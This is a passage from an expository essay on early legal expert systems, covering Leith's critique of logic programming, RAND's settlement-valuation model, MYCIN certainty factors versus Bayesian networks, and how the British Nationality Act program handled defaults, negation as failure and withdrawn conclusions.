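Philip Leith went further and denied that the law has an agreed core for a program to encode. His doctoral thesis criticized legal expert systems and dismissed logic programming in a page or two. One of his examiners was keen on Prolog, and the examiners required him to deal with the subject more fully. He published the extra work in The Computer Journal in 1986 as *Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming*. The journal distanced itself from the article, and the argument spread to The Guardian, where Robert Kowalski replied in April 1987.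 Leith later admitted that his tone was "perhaps less measured than it might otherwise have been".

One of Leith's objections, about the word "if", seems to fail. Logicians have long warned that "if ... then" in formal logic differs from its ordinary meaning, and Leith thought that the Imperial College team had ignored the warning. In textbook logic, "if the moon is made of cheese, Peter is a British citizen" is true simply because the moon is not made of cheese. But a Prolog program would not conclude from this rule that Peter is a citizen, because the engine draws a rule's conclusion only after it has established the conditions. Leith also treats the team's ordinary rules as counterfactuals, although the team handled the Act's "would have" provisions as a separate and much harder problem. The rule he prints as his example is close to the first attempt at section 1(1), which the team had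 to rewrite.

Leith's view of law as a contest is much stronger. He calls law "agonistic", meaning that a legal position develops through confrontation with an opposing one. He and John Morison had interviewed barristers, who valued knowledge of procedure above knowledge of the rules. One said the choice of judge made a difference in all but a very few clear cases. Another described liquor licensing, where earlier decisions had addressed every word of the statute and wealthy clients paid their lawyers to argue the smallest point. Leith concluded that an expert system fixes one interpretation of law that people constantly reinterpret. He asks readers to imagine two users in court, each waving a printout at the judge and claiming it shows they should win.

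The picture is not quite fair, because opposing lawyers already go into court with written arguments that their own side should win, and this isn't considered absurd. It would be absurd to treat either printout as an authority. Barristers are also an unrepresentative source on how often the law is clear, because people rarely pay them to argue about clear cases. Groothuis found no errors of content in the Dutch housing decisions she checked, which would be hard to explain if every legal rule were as open to argument as the licensing law. Leith's account fits Johnson's case well, but it is a poor description of the housing claims.

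### What the defenders said they were encoding

The Imperial College team's best defence was that they had never tried to simulate legal reasoning and had chosen an unusually suitable statute, which Routen and Bench-Capon also treat as a special case. This defends the 1986 paper well, but members of the group had earlier made much larger claims. Leith quotes Marek Sergot writing in 1982 that a suitable logical formulation of the law "can function as a program which interprets the law". Kowalski had written in 1980 that first-order predicate logic was the only language suitable for representing information. Leith exaggerated if he attributed these ambitions to the nationality program, but he did not invent them.

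Richard Susskind wrote in his review of Gardner's book that any computer system that tries to solve legal problems "necessarily makes a whole set of jurisprudential assumptions". According to Morris, Susskind argued in his 1987 book that an expert system should encode an expert's formulation of the law and need not encode the law itself. The system's conclusions therefore depend on whether the formulation is accurate, and on whether a court would find an unstated exception based on principle or on the purpose of the rule. Susskind advised builders to avoid areas of law where experts disagree significantly.

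For some programs, it is clear whose reading of the law went in. The Latent Damage System contained Phillip Capper's, and the publisher sold it under his name and Susskind's, much like a textbook, so a lawyer could use the names to decide how far to trust it. The nationality program cannot be defended in the same way, because no expert backed its rules. Experts can also agree and still be wrong, as Hill's lawyer, the prosecutor and the trial judge were about "and".

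Morris, who wrote his thesis as a law student with an adviser in computing science, extends Susskind's argument. A lawyer has to choose a reading of the statute before advising a client, and if the same lawyer encodes that reading, the program's advice rests on the same choice. Two lawyers who read the statute differently will write programs that give conflicting advice, but they would have given conflicting advice anyway. Morris therefore sees the need for interpretation as a criticism of laws, not of expert systems. He thinks critics implicitly demand perfection, when they should ask whether a program is "no worse than a lawyer", or at least better than the help people would otherwise get, which is often none.

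I find no good reply to this as far as ordinary advice is concerned.

The main exception, Morris notes, is that a client may bring facts the lawyer never expected. Suppose a railway lawyer had encoded the rule that a car is equipped if it has an automatic coupler. The lawyer might well change that rule after learning that the two couplers in Johnson's case would not lock together, since the rule would then defeat the purpose of the Act. The program would still report that the dining car was properly equipped. Morris suggests warning users about such limits or involving a human adviser. He advises against leaving out the provisions that cause trouble, because that would not be even "better than nothing" for the user.

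A mistaken reading also affects more people when it is written into a program. A lawyer who misunderstands "and" misadvises some clients, and may learn better from an opponent or a colleague. A program applies the same mistake to every user until somebody notices and corrects it, and the users see only the reading its author chose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar gap in present-day AI systems governed by written principles. Legal systems have safeguards for ambiguous wording, such as appeal courts that review how judges interpret it, but the methods for training AI systems to follow principles have nothing comparable.

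Susskind's and Morris's replies work only for advice. A client who doesn't accept an expert's formulation of the law can go to a different expert, but the losing side in a lawsuit can't, and can fairly ask why the other side's expert should decide what "equipped" means. The Supreme Court had to give reasons for its reading of the word, and that reading bound the railroad because the law gave the court authority to decide. Capper's name on the box gave the Latent Damage System some credibility with solicitors, but it could not have given the system authority over their opponents.

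## How did the systems handle doubt about facts and outcomes?

Johnson and the railroad agreed about what had happened at Promontory, but people who go to court often disagree about the events as well as the law. The nationality program could not handle disputes about events. It asked where Peter was born and treated the answer as certain, which is reasonable for a fact on a birth certificate but not for a conversation that two people remember differently.

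At RAND, Donald Waterman and Mark Peterson wrote a program that estimated how much a disputed claim might settle for. The builders of MYCIN, a medical program, gave each rule and fact a number for how strongly they believed it, and builders of other expert systems adopted the idea.

### Facts, doctrine and damages

In Berman and Hafner's invented case of the flooded basement, the buyer's lawyer can tell him only that his chances are "uncertain". The jury may not believe the buyer's account of what the broker told him, or may doubt that the broker knew about the drainage. The court may apply either the older rule about brokers or the stricter new one. Even if the buyer wins on both points, he may have trouble proving the full amount of his loss.

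Each doubt calls for different work by the lawyer, so it helps to keep them apart. Suppose the lawyer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the court will hold brokers liable for defects they should have found, and a 40 percent chance that it will insist on actual knowledge. The jury is 90 percent likely to find that a careful broker would have noticed the problem, but only 30 percent likely to find that this one knew. Then:

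```
chance of winning = (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.3) = 0.66
```

With $30,000 at stake and a 0.66 probability of winning, the claim is worth $19,800 on average. The single probability doesn't show that the value would rise to $27,000 or fall to $9,000 if a higher court settled the doctrine, or that another witness to what the broker knew would matter only under the narrower doctrine.

The amount of the award may also vary. A guaranteed $30,000 has the same average as an even chance of $10,000 or $50,000, but a buyer who owes a contractor $20,000 would much prefer the guaranteed sum.

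### The RAND system

Waterman and Peterson studied how lawyers and insurance adjusters valued product liability claims, which concern injuries caused by defective goods. They wrote what they learned as rules in a program called LDS. The rules combined formal law with informal knowledge of procedure and strategy. LDS worked through a restricted kind of case and produced a dollar value for the claim.

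Berman and Hafner adapted the method to the flooded basement. Two of their sample rules are roughly:

```
increase the loss factor by 70% of the economic loss
   if the economic loss is over $2,500
   and the house already had the defect when the buyer bought it
   and the broker knew of the defect

increase the sympathy factor by 10% of the economic loss
   if the broker is associated with a national chain
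```

On a loss of $30,000, the first rule adds $21,000 and the second adds $3,000. The 70 percent may include a discount for the risk of losing, but the rule doesn't separate that risk from anything else. The second rule records an assumption that jurors think a big company can absorb a loss more easily than a home buyer can. That assumption could help someone predict a verdict, but it isn't law, and a judge could not properly give it as a reason for a verdict.

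Waterman and Peterson were themselves dissatisfied with rules like these. In a passage that Berman and Hafner quote, they complain that the rules are "too specific" and that the chains of reasoning are "ad hoc products of the facts in particular cases". They proposed a more general structure, which estimates the loss, the chance of establishing liability, the plaintiff's own share of responsibility, the effect of the people involved (litigants, lawyers and judge), and the strategic context, such as timing and publicity. In Berman and Hafner's example, the loss is $30,000, the chance of liability is 0.8, and the buyer bears 30 percent of the responsibility. The people involved favour the buyer slightly, and the context favours the broker slightly:

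```
value = $30,000 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 1.1 × 0.9 = $16,632
```

A rough estimate is good enough for settling. If a trial would cost each side about $5,000 and both accept the estimate, the buyer gains from any offer above $11,632 and the broker gains from paying anything below $21,632. A payment of $16,000 would still suit both of them if the true chance of liability were 0.7 or 0.9.

A court, however, can't award 80 percent of the damages to reflect an 80 percent chance that the claim is good. It awards $21,000 if it finds the broker liable and the buyer 30 percent responsible, and nothing if it finds the broker not liable.

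Berman and Hafner suggest that courts might offer litigants a computer-predicted settlement. They expect this would end many lawsuits, since the parties would save legal fees and avoid the risk of total defeat. They do not discuss the problem that one of the factors under context is the plaintiff's immediate need for money. A plaintiff who can't afford to wait will accept less, so an accurate prediction gives that plaintiff a lower figure. A private lawyer has to take this into account, but it is hard to see why a court should endorse the lower figure.

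### When the doctrine changes

Under the old rule of contributory negligence, a plaintiff who was partly to blame for the injury recovered nothing. Comparative negligence, which California adopted in 1975, reduces the award by the plaintiff's share of the blame. For the home buyer, the responsibility figure in the formula would be 0 under the old rule and 0.7 under the new one.

Waterman and Peterson were using LDS to study how changes in legal doctrine affect settlements (*Rule-Based Models of Legal Expertise*, 1980). Rule-based programs suit this kind of comparison because a researcher can replace one rule, keep the facts the same and see how the settlement value changes.

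However, the comparison holds only if juries follow the doctrine. Shanley's *Comparative Negligence and Jury Behavior* examined 675 car accident trials in San Francisco County in the 1970s, about half of them under each rule. Juries didn't strictly follow either rule, so the change raised awards by less than it would have under strict application, though by considerably more than conventional wisdom predicted. A program that encoded the two doctrines as written would therefore have overestimated the effect of the change, and one that encoded conventional wisdom would probably have underestimated it.

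### What the RAND work found

The RAND conclusions about LDS are favourable but fairly general. In *Models of Legal Decisionmaking*, Waterman and Peterson (1981) conclude that rules can describe "at least some aspects" of the settlement process. They propose asking litigators to review the rules and comparing the program's figures with actual settlements. In *Evaluating Civil Claims*, Waterman and Peterson (1985) are more confident, and write that a rule-based model can capture "much of the richness and flexibility of legal reasoning". They present the program as a way for researchers and litigators to understand how people value claims, which is a less demanding aim than valuing claims correctly.

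Agreement with actual settlements would also have been ambiguous, because it would have shown that the program reproduced the market value of claims, including any habits of overpaying or underpaying that litigators shared.

RAND also studied how useful such programs might be to insurers, companies and law firms with many lawsuits. *New Tools for Reducing Civil Litigation Expenses* (Peterson, 1983) lists rule-based modelling alongside decision analysis and two ways of studying an organization's open and closed claims. Litigants had tried all four methods, but most were not in wide use. According to IAAIL, the field's international association, Waterman and Peterson later explored expert systems for asbestosis claims. Asbestosis was a sensible choice because thousands of people were bringing similar claims against the same companies.

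### Two places to put the doubt

LDS's programming language, ROSIE, distinguished between statements known to be true, statements known to be false, and statements about which the program had no information. LDS could therefore represent "nobody knows whether the broker knew", but not "he probably knew".

The designers considered two remedies. One was to add premises about uncertainty to each rule, so that a rule about the broker's knowledge might also require a document or an independent witness to confirm it. The other was to run the program as though every fact were certain and correct the total at the end. (For imprecise terms, they looked to how lawyers had used each term before.)

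Extra premises link the doubt to the fact that causes it, so an explanation can show the user what is missing. But they make every rule longer, and a rule that requires a document cannot give any weight to two fairly good witnesses.

A correction at the end is much simpler, but it can fail when a doubtful fact determines which rules apply. As Waterman and Peterson point out in their 1981 report, changing a material fact changes the whole chain of rules. The claim may be for fraud if the broker knew of the defect and for negligent inspection if he did not, and the two claims have different rules on damages and on the buyer's own carelessness. No single discount on the fraud figure gives the right value for both possibilities. The user would have to run the program twice and weight the results, as in the calculation that produced 0.66. Ten doubtful facts, each either true or false, could require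 1,024 runs.

### How certainty factors work

MYCIN's method avoided separate runs by carrying the doubt along with each conclusion. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1, where 1 means certainly true, −1 certainly false, and 0 no evidence either way. The main formulas are short:

```
conditions joined by "and"  = the lowest of their factors
conditions joined by "or"   = the highest of their factors
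conclusion of a rule        = factor of conditions × factor of rule
two rules for a conclusion  = x + y(1 − x)
```

The last line applies when both rules support the conclusion, with factors x and y.

*Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (Doyle, 1983) gives the example of an investment program. If the client is in the 50 percent income bracket and studies market trends carefully, there is evidence of strength 0.8 for investing in high technology. Suppose the income bracket has a certainty factor of 1 and the careful study has a factor of 0.5. The program multiplies the lower factor, 0.5, by 0.8, which gives the recommendation a factor of 0.4.

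Applied to the customer who slipped on spilled milk, the last formula combines witnesses. Suppose two shoppers each remember seeing the milk half an hour before the fall, and each memory gets a factor of 0.6:

```
0.6 + 0.6(1 − 0.6) = 0.84
```

A third shopper brings the total to 0.936. The total never goes above 1 and doesn't depend on the order of the witnesses, which is convenient for a program that collects evidence piece by piece.

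But suppose the second shopper never saw the milk and is repeating what the first one said. The support should stay at 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.84. Ten people repeating the same rumour would raise the result above 0.999. A programmer can write a special rule for shoppers who have talked to each other, but has to anticipate each connection.

The rule for "and" has a different fault. Suppose the customer must prove that the shop was careless, that the carelessness caused the fall, and that the fall caused the broken wrist, each with a factor of 0.7. Taking the lowest gives 0.7 for the whole claim. If the three numbers were probabilities and the elements were independent, the chance that all three were true would be:

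```
0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343
```

So the claim looks strong on one calculation and more likely wrong than right on the other. Neither calculation is safe to use without knowing how the elements are connected. Evidence that the milk had been there for forty minutes supports both carelessness and causation, so these two elements will tend to be true or false together. If three elements each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that all three are true could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.7. The lowest factor is therefore the highest probability the customer's whole claim could have.

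### What the numbers mean

These comparisons treat certainty factors as probabilities, but MYCIN's builders defined a positive factor as the proportion of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes. If the chance that the milk had been there for half an hour was 50 percent before anybody gave evidence, a factor of 0.6 removes 60 percent of the remaining 50 percentage points and raises the chance to 80 percent. If the chance was 10 percent at first, the same factor raises it to only 64 percent.

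The formula for combining witnesses doesn't fit this definition well, even when the witnesses are independent:

| Chance before any evidence | After one witness | After two, by the formula | After two, by probability theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% | 86% | 97% |

The values in the last column are higher because evidence that lifts an unlikely claim from 10 to 64 percent must be very strong, and a second independent piece of the same strength leaves little doubt. The formula therefore gives too little weight to independent witnesses and too much to witnesses who share a source.

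Experts also found the numbers hard to supply. Doyle reports that they readily stated a rule but tried to avoid attaching a figure such as 0.8 to it. If asked again, they often gave a different figure, depending on the day, their mood or the previous question. When designers varied the figures by less than 30 percent, most systems performed the same. This was good for users, but Doyle took it as a sign that the numbers did not mean quite what they seemed to.

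The tolerance would not apply to many legal questions. Reducing a probability of 0.7 by 30 percent takes it just below one half, so a claimant could lose a civil claim. In the RAND settlement formula, the value changes in proportion to the chance of liability, so the same reduction would cut a settlement value of $16,632 to $11,642.

Doyle proposed asking experts for exceptions instead of numbers. He argued that a figure of 0.3 usually means the expert knows of many cases in which the rule fails. The expert could state the rule without qualification, watch it go wrong on test cases and add the exceptions one at a time. A rule might then be to believe a shopper who remembers the milk unless the shopper could not have seen that part of the floor. Listing exceptions also produces better explanations, because a system that chains certainty factors can only explain "numbers with more numbers".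 But Doyle conceded that a probability may come from physical measurement or long experience, with no list of exceptions behind it, and he had no complete solution for combining such probabilities with exceptions. The chance that a particular jury will dislike a particular broker seems to be a probability of this kind.

Kevin Ashley later called techniques like certainty factors ad hoc and unreliable, which is a fair criticism of the formulas. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's principal author, came close to this view in 1992, when he and David Heckerman published *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*. The paper set out the limits of certainty factors and recommended belief networks instead.

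### Bayesian networks

The replacement, usually called a Bayesian network, is a diagram of possible facts, with arrows showing which facts directly influence others. Each fact has a table giving its probability for every combination of the facts that point to it. When a user enters new evidence, the program recalculates every probability by the ordinary rules of probability. Judea Pearl and others developed the method in the 1980s.

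This fixes the problem of the second shopper. If both shoppers saw the floor for themselves, the diagram has an arrow from the milk to each statement. The first statement raises the probability from 50 to 80 percent, and the second raises it to 94 percent. If the second shopper is only repeating the first, the arrow to the second statement comes from the first statement, and the probability stays at 80 percent. The network can also represent the link between carelessness and causation, so nobody has to choose between 0.7 and 0.343 without looking at the evidence.

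However, the network needs more numbers. A fact with five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities, one for each combination. Medicine has records of how often patients with a disease show a symptom, but nobody keeps comparable records of how often shoppers misremember a spill, so the lawyer would have to guess. Doyle's reluctant experts would presumably be even more reluctant to supply 32 figures. The network ensures that the guesses are consistent with one another and can show which ones affect the result most, but it does not make them accurate.

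### Is proof a number?

If the numbers were accurate, a program could apply the civil standard of proof (the "balance of probabilities" in England, the "preponderance of the evidence" in the United States) by checking whether the claim is more than 50 percent likely. Courts often describe the standard in similar terms but don't consistently apply it that way.

Judges commonly tell juries to decide whether the claimant has proved each element on the balance of probabilities. In the spilled milk example, a customer who proves three independent elements at 70 percent each therefore wins, although the chance that all three are true is only 34 percent. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen took this as one reason to think that legal proof does not follow the ordinary rules of probability. MYCIN's rule of taking the lowest factor comes closer to the instruction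 to juries, although nobody designed it for that purpose. Some scholars of evidence reply that juries compare the claimant's whole account with the defendant's and accept the more plausible one, rather than multiplying probabilities or taking the lowest.

Statistical evidence can be hard to assess even when only one fact must be proved. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus had forced a driver off the road in Massachusetts at night. She could not identify it, but the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses on that street. The state's highest court held that favourable mathematical chances were not enough to send the case to a jury. A program with a 50 percent threshold would have found for the driver. One can defend the court on the ground that a verdict should rest on evidence about the particular bus, or criticize it for leaving a probable victim without a remedy. Either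 way, the programmer needs a theory of what counts as proof, in addition to an estimate of probability.

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. One hesitant witness might justify a probability of 70 percent, and so might a week of testimony from twenty witnesses. In the first case, a judge may reasonably want to hear more evidence, or count its absence against the side that could have produced it. In criminal trials, courts have generally refused to express "beyond reasonable doubt" as a number.

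These objections matter little for LDS. Its users wanted to know what a claim was worth, and a probability is the right thing to estimate for that purpose if it accounts for how juries actually treat the evidence. But the 0.8 in the settlement formula is a forecast of what the court will decide. A judge cannot use it to decide the case, because that would mean predicting his or her own verdict.

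## Could the systems withdraw a conclusion when the facts changed?

When a court lacks evidence on some point, it often doesn't have to estimate a probability, because the law supplies an assumption that holds until somebody disproves it. For example, an accused person is presumed innocent. Such assumptions let people decide cases on incomplete information, but they also mean that a later discovery can overturn a conclusion that was correct when it was reached.

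The nationality program, at least, could change its answer when a user added a new fact, although some accounts suggest that legal expert systems could not do this because they relied on logic. Its developers discussed the problem in 1986. The program had more trouble with missing information, and it could not help once somebody had acted on an answer.

### Why more facts can mean fewer conclusions

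Classical logic is monotonic, which means that added information never removes a conclusion already drawn. Gordon, in *The Importance of Nonmonotonicity for Legal Reasoning*, defines this in terms of sets: if a set of premises implies a proposition, so does every larger set that contains those premises. In symbols, where Γ and Δ are sets of premises, A is a conclusion and ⊢ means "implies":

```
if Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊆ Δ, then Δ ⊢ A
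```

In mathematics, a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers still holds when somebody proves another theorem. The simplest rules in the nationality program work the same way. If Peter was born in the UK after the Act came into force, to a father who was a British citizen at the time of the birth, Peter acquired citizenship at birth. Nothing the user adds about Peter's mother or schooling can change that.

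Under legal rules with exceptions, a new fact can reverse a conclusion even when all the earlier facts still hold. Gordon, in *The Argument Construction Set*, takes an example from the German civil code, under which contracts are generally valid, but contracts with minors are not, unless a guardian ratifies them. Suppose a shop sues a customer who has not paid for a bicycle. If the shop proves only that they made an agreement, the contract is valid. If the customer then proves that he was 16, it is not. If the shop then produces a letter of approval from his guardian, it is valid again.

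A programmer could try to stay within classical logic by writing the exceptions into the rule:

```
a contract is valid
   if the parties agreed to it
   and (neither party was a minor, or a guardian ratified it)
```

This rule is monotonic, but it gives no result until somebody proves that the customer was an adult or that a guardian approved. Without evidence about his age, classical logic implies neither that the contract is valid nor that it isn't. A judge still has to decide the case, and Gordon observes that a finding of "guilty or not guilty" would not do that in a criminal trial.

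He gives two further reasons for stating general rules and exceptions separately. One is that people have to remember the law. A driver who has just had an accident must decide on the spot whether to stay and for how long, and a short rule that is usually right helps more than a complete one that nobody can memorize. The other is that it saves the parties work. If every exception were part of the rule, they would have to deal with all of them in every case, if only to agree that they did not apply. When the exceptions are separate, the side that would benefit from one has to raise it and find the evidence, and most never come up.

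The law would still need these presumptions even with better estimates of probability. Gordon points out that the law presumes defendants innocent even though they are typically guilty. The presumption reflects a judgement that punishing an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

### The baby outside the hospital

Section 1(2) of the British Nationality Act contains a presumption about newborn babies whom somebody finds abandoned in the UK. Under section 1(1), a baby born in the UK is a citizen only if a parent is a citizen or settled there, and usually nobody knows who an abandoned baby's parents are. Section 1(2) therefore provides that the baby "shall, unless the contrary is shown, be deemed" to meet these conditions. Sergot and colleagues turned it into a rule that ends with two negative conditions:

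```
X acquires British citizenship on date D under section 1(2)
   if X was found abandoned in the UK as a newborn baby
   and X was found on D
   and D is on or after commencement
   and not [X was not born in the UK on or after commencement]
   and not [X was not born to a parent who qualifies]
```

Each of these conditions contains "not" twice. In classical logic the two would cancel out, and the last line would require proof that the baby had a qualifying parent. That would defeat the purpose of the section, which is to help babies whose parents are unknown. So the outer "not" has to mean "it has not been shown that", while the inner "not" has to mean that the statement following it is actually false.

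Prolog's "not" has only the outer meaning. It works by negation as failure, which means the program treats a statement as false when every attempt to prove it fails. The team worked out what would happen if the inner "not" worked this way too. When both parents are unknown, the program cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent, so it concludes that the baby has none. That conclusion counts as showing the contrary, so the presumption falls and the baby is not a citizen, which is the opposite of what Parliament intended.

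The team's solution was to replace the inner negatives with positive statements that the program would have to prove. "Not born in the UK" became "born outside the UK", and "not born on or after commencement" became "born before commencement". The condition about parents needed a rule of its own:

```
X was born to parents who do not qualify
   if F is the father of X
   and M is the mother of X
   and F does not qualify
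   and M does not qualify
```

The program can prove this only if it knows who both parents are. If the mother comes forward and turns out to be a foreign visitor, but nobody can identify the father, the baby remains a citizen. That seems right, because he may have been British.

Sergot and colleagues would have liked to define "does not qualify" by rules as well, but the Act was too large for them to work through every route to citizenship or settlement and state how a parent might fail to meet it. The program asked the user instead, but only after it had established the baby's circumstances and the user had identified both parents. A user who didn't know the answer could run a separate consultation about each parent. The team thought this reasonable for most practical purposes, though not entirely satisfactory.

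Suppose somebody finds a newborn girl outside a hospital in Leeds on 10 March 1984, and the staff call her Anna. In June an official asks the program whether Anna is a British citizen. Section 1(1) fails because the program has no record of a parent. Under section 1(2), the program establishes that somebody found her as a newborn baby in the UK after commencement. It then fails to prove that she was born abroad, that she was born before commencement, or that her parents do not qualify. The last proof fails because the program cannot identify her father. The program takes each failure to mean that the statement is false, so it concludes that Anna acquired citizenship on 10 March. It cannot show that she has lost it since, so it answers yes.

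In September the police trace Anna's parents, two tourists who were neither citizens nor settled in the UK. The official enters who they are and that neither of them qualified, and runs the same query again:

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Was Anna found as a newborn in the UK after commencement? | Yes | Yes |
| Can the program prove that she was born abroad or before commencement? | No | No |
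| Can it prove that neither parent qualifies? | No | Yes |
| Is she a citizen under section 1(2)? | Yes | No |

The official only added premises, yet a conclusion that followed from the original set no longer followed from the larger one. The program's reasoning was therefore non-monotonic.

### Ashley's analysis and its footnote

In *Modeling Statutory Reasoning*, a chapter of his Cambridge University Press book, Ashley (2017) uses the same section to explain one difficulty of putting statutes into logic. The abandoned child is a citizen by default. If the parents later turn up and do not qualify, that conclusion may have to be withdrawn, which classical logic does not allow.

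Sergot and colleagues, who wrote the program, reported this difficulty themselves in 1986. They called this kind of default reasoning "nonmonotonic" and said that if the parents were discovered, the earlier conclusion "would have to be withdrawn".

Ashley notes in a footnote, citing Thomas Gordon, that Prolog is non-monotonic and that the problem was that the program was written for a user with perfect information. Without the footnote, the main text could easily suggest that the program could not withdraw its June answer.

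Prolog could therefore withdraw a conclusion, although some accounts say it could not. Those accounts are right only about plain Horn clauses, which have only positive conditions and belong to classical logic. The nationality program used an extended form that also allows negative conditions, and Anna's answer changes because of one of these. The technique predates the 1980s. Planner, an AI programming language from around 1970, had an operator that succeeded when an attempted proof failed, and McCarty wrote TAXMAN in a version of a related language, Micro-Planner.

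The footnote's criticism of the program is fairer. A user with perfect information would have known about the tourists in June, and nobody would have had to withdraw anything. The program asked its questions as though the user could always answer them. This does little harm when the question is where Peter was born, but it is odd for section 1(2), which Parliament wrote for cases where nobody has the information. The team dealt with that section by careful rewording, but a user who could not answer a question elsewhere had more difficulty.

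### When missing information counts as false

Negation as failure worked well for most of the Act's exceptions. Peter's father William became a citizen under section 11(1), but section 11(2) excludes some people from that route. The team wrote separate rules for when a person is "prevented by 11.2" and added a condition to the main rule that the person is not prevented. If the program cannot show that William falls within the exclusion, it assumes that he does not.

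Likewise, the program concludes that a person is still a citizen on a later date only if it fails to prove that they have ceased to be one. So it relied on a default every time it confirmed somebody's citizenship on a given date, including Peter's.

This practice rests on the closed-world assumption, which is that the program knows or can derive everything that is true and relevant. People make the same assumption when they read a railway timetable. If it lists no train at three in the morning, they conclude that there isn't one. The conclusion is sound only if the timetable is complete.

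A rule base may be incomplete. Sergot and colleagues remarked that it is "notoriously difficult" in law to find every provision that might bear on a case. If a statute missing from the program also conferred British citizenship, the program would wrongly report that people covered by that statute were not citizens. Courts can also create exceptions that no statute contains. Gordon illustrates this with the rule banning vehicles from the park. A court can let in baby carriages by recognizing an unwritten exception, without holding that they are not vehicles. A program that treats its list of exceptions as complete would apply the ban to baby carriages until somebody added the new exception.

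The Imperial College team saw that in such areas they would have to give up negation as failure and use a program that treats a statement as false only if it can prove it false. But this could require full first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some" and "not", and programs that could handle it were much slower than Prolog.

Facts can also be missing. A girl born in Leeds in 1984 might have a dead mother and an unknown father. Her mother may have been settled in the UK, but nobody can find the papers. The program tries to prove that the girl has a qualifying parent, fails, and reports that she is not a citizen under section 1(1). It would give the same answer about a child whose parents were known to be tourists, even though that child has no claim under that subsection and the girl's guardian needs to look for documents. An official who has to decide today may be right to refuse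 the girl a passport for lack of proof, but that does not establish that she is not British. RAND's language ROSIE at least kept such unknowns separate.

Gordon accepts that the closed-world assumption is a form of non-monotonic reasoning, but objects that it gives too little control over who has to prove what. Two versions of the contract rule show the difficulty:

```
a contract is valid if the parties agreed and both were adults

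a contract is valid if the parties agreed and not [one was a minor]
```

The two rules always give the same result when all the facts are known. If nobody knows the age of the customer who bought the bicycle, the shop loses under the rule about adults and wins under the rule about minors. A programmer who chooses one wording over the other therefore decides who bears the burden of proof, and could easily do so without noticing.

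Gordon concludes that the closed-world assumption is not useful for legal expert systems. This seems too strong, because the nationality team did get the burden right in section 1(2). But they had to do it condition by condition, and a lawyer checking their rules against the Act would have needed to understand Prolog's "not".

### Kowalski's proposals

Kowalski wrote in 1989 that negation as failure supplies the "only if" half of a definition whether or not anybody intended it. If a programmer writes that people are citizens if they meet condition A or if they meet condition B, Prolog behaves as though the programmer had added that there are no other routes to citizenship.

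Sometimes a statute does list every way to acquire a status. Section 37(4) of the Act states that after commencement nobody can be a Commonwealth citizen or a British subject "otherwise than under this Act". Kowalski suggested that programmers should declare which definitions are complete, and that the program should treat a failed proof as a negative answer (negation as failure) only for those. It could then conclude firmly that someone was not a citizen.

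This would have removed some of the program's false certainty, but Kowalski only sketched the idea and did not report a trial of it. It also handles gaps in the rules better than gaps in the evidence. The Act may list every route to citizenship, but the girl whose mother's papers are lost still has a gap in her file. Somebody would still have to decide which records were complete enough to treat a missing fact as false.

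His other proposal was to treat provisions that state what must not be the case, such as the limits on depriving people of citizenship, as integrity constraints. The term comes from database design and means a statement that must stay consistent with everything the program holds. If the rules and facts contradict the constraint, the program has to withhold something, and the wording of the statute often indicates what.

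One of his examples comes from the rules for children born in the UK who would otherwise be stateless. Such a child takes a parent's status, which may be that of a British Dependent Territories citizen, a British Overseas citizen or a British subject. But the child does not become a British subject through one parent if the other parent gives it one of the two kinds of citizenship. Kowalski built this constraint into the rule, which in outline becomes:

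```
X is a British subject
   if X was born in the UK and would otherwise be stateless
   and P is a parent of X
   and P is a British subject
   and not [X is a British Dependent Territories citizen]
   and not [X is a British Overseas citizen]
```

If the user enters only that the mother is a British subject, the program concludes that the child is one too. If the user then adds that the father is a British Overseas citizen, the program gives the child the father's status instead. As in Anna's case, the program drops the earlier conclusion without anyone having to delete anything.

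Section 50(5) was harder to handle because it restricts a fact the user supplies. People do not count as "ordinarily resident" in the UK while they are there in breach of the immigration laws. Suppose a user enters that a woman was ordinarily resident in 1984 and later learns that she had overstayed her visa. One of Kowalski's methods keeps the entry but adds "and not in breach of the immigration laws" to every rule that relies on ordinary residence, including the definition of "settled", so that the entry has no consequences. He admitted that it is hard to find every such rule in a long and complex text, and the program would still treat the woman as resident wherever the programmer missed one.

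Both changes, like his treatment of the rules on deprivation, move exceptions away from where the statute puts them. Gordon had given up on Horn clauses for this reason. According to Gordon, his group was excited by Prolog at first, but most of the texts they wanted to encode stated a general rule in one place and its exceptions in another, and forcing these into a flat list of clauses felt like using logic for something it was never meant to do. He built a system called Oblog that kept the exceptions separate. In Oblog, a rule that contracts are valid means that an agreement in the proper form counts as valid until an exception applies, not that all contracts are valid, which would be false.

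### Conclusions that the program had stored

Anna's status changed in September because the official ran the query again. Prolog works out each answer from the facts it has at the time, so an outdated conclusion disappears when the program can no longer derive it. A forward-chaining engine instead adds its conclusions to its facts.

In the insurance example, the engine found no written disapproval, so it stored "the application counts as approved" and then "the policy is back in force". If the company later finds proof that it sent the customer a disapproval on 20 April, well within the time limit, and a clerk enters the letter, Rule 3 no longer applies. But both conclusions are still in the store. On the engine's next pass, the conditions of Rule 2 are even met again, because one of them is the engine's own earlier conclusion. The program therefore still reports that the policy is in force,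 even though the rules are correct.

AI researchers had a remedy for this called reason maintenance. The program records what each conclusion depends on. "The policy is back in force" depends on "the application counts as approved", which depends on the absence of a disapproval. When the letter arrives, the program follows these links and withdraws both conclusions. Jon Doyle, who later recommended exceptions in place of certainty factors, published an early version in 1979. Gordon based his Argument Construction Set, a prototype for lawyers building an argument, on the same idea. He wanted lawyers to be able to revise an interpretation of the law and have the program help withdraw only the conclusions that depended on the old one.

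Gordon explains that reason maintenance and non-monotonic logic serve different purposes. Reason maintenance keeps stored conclusions consistent as premises are added or withdrawn, but does not determine what to presume when evidence is missing. Non-monotonic logic supplies those presumptions, but does not determine which stored conclusions to remove when a premise is withdrawn.

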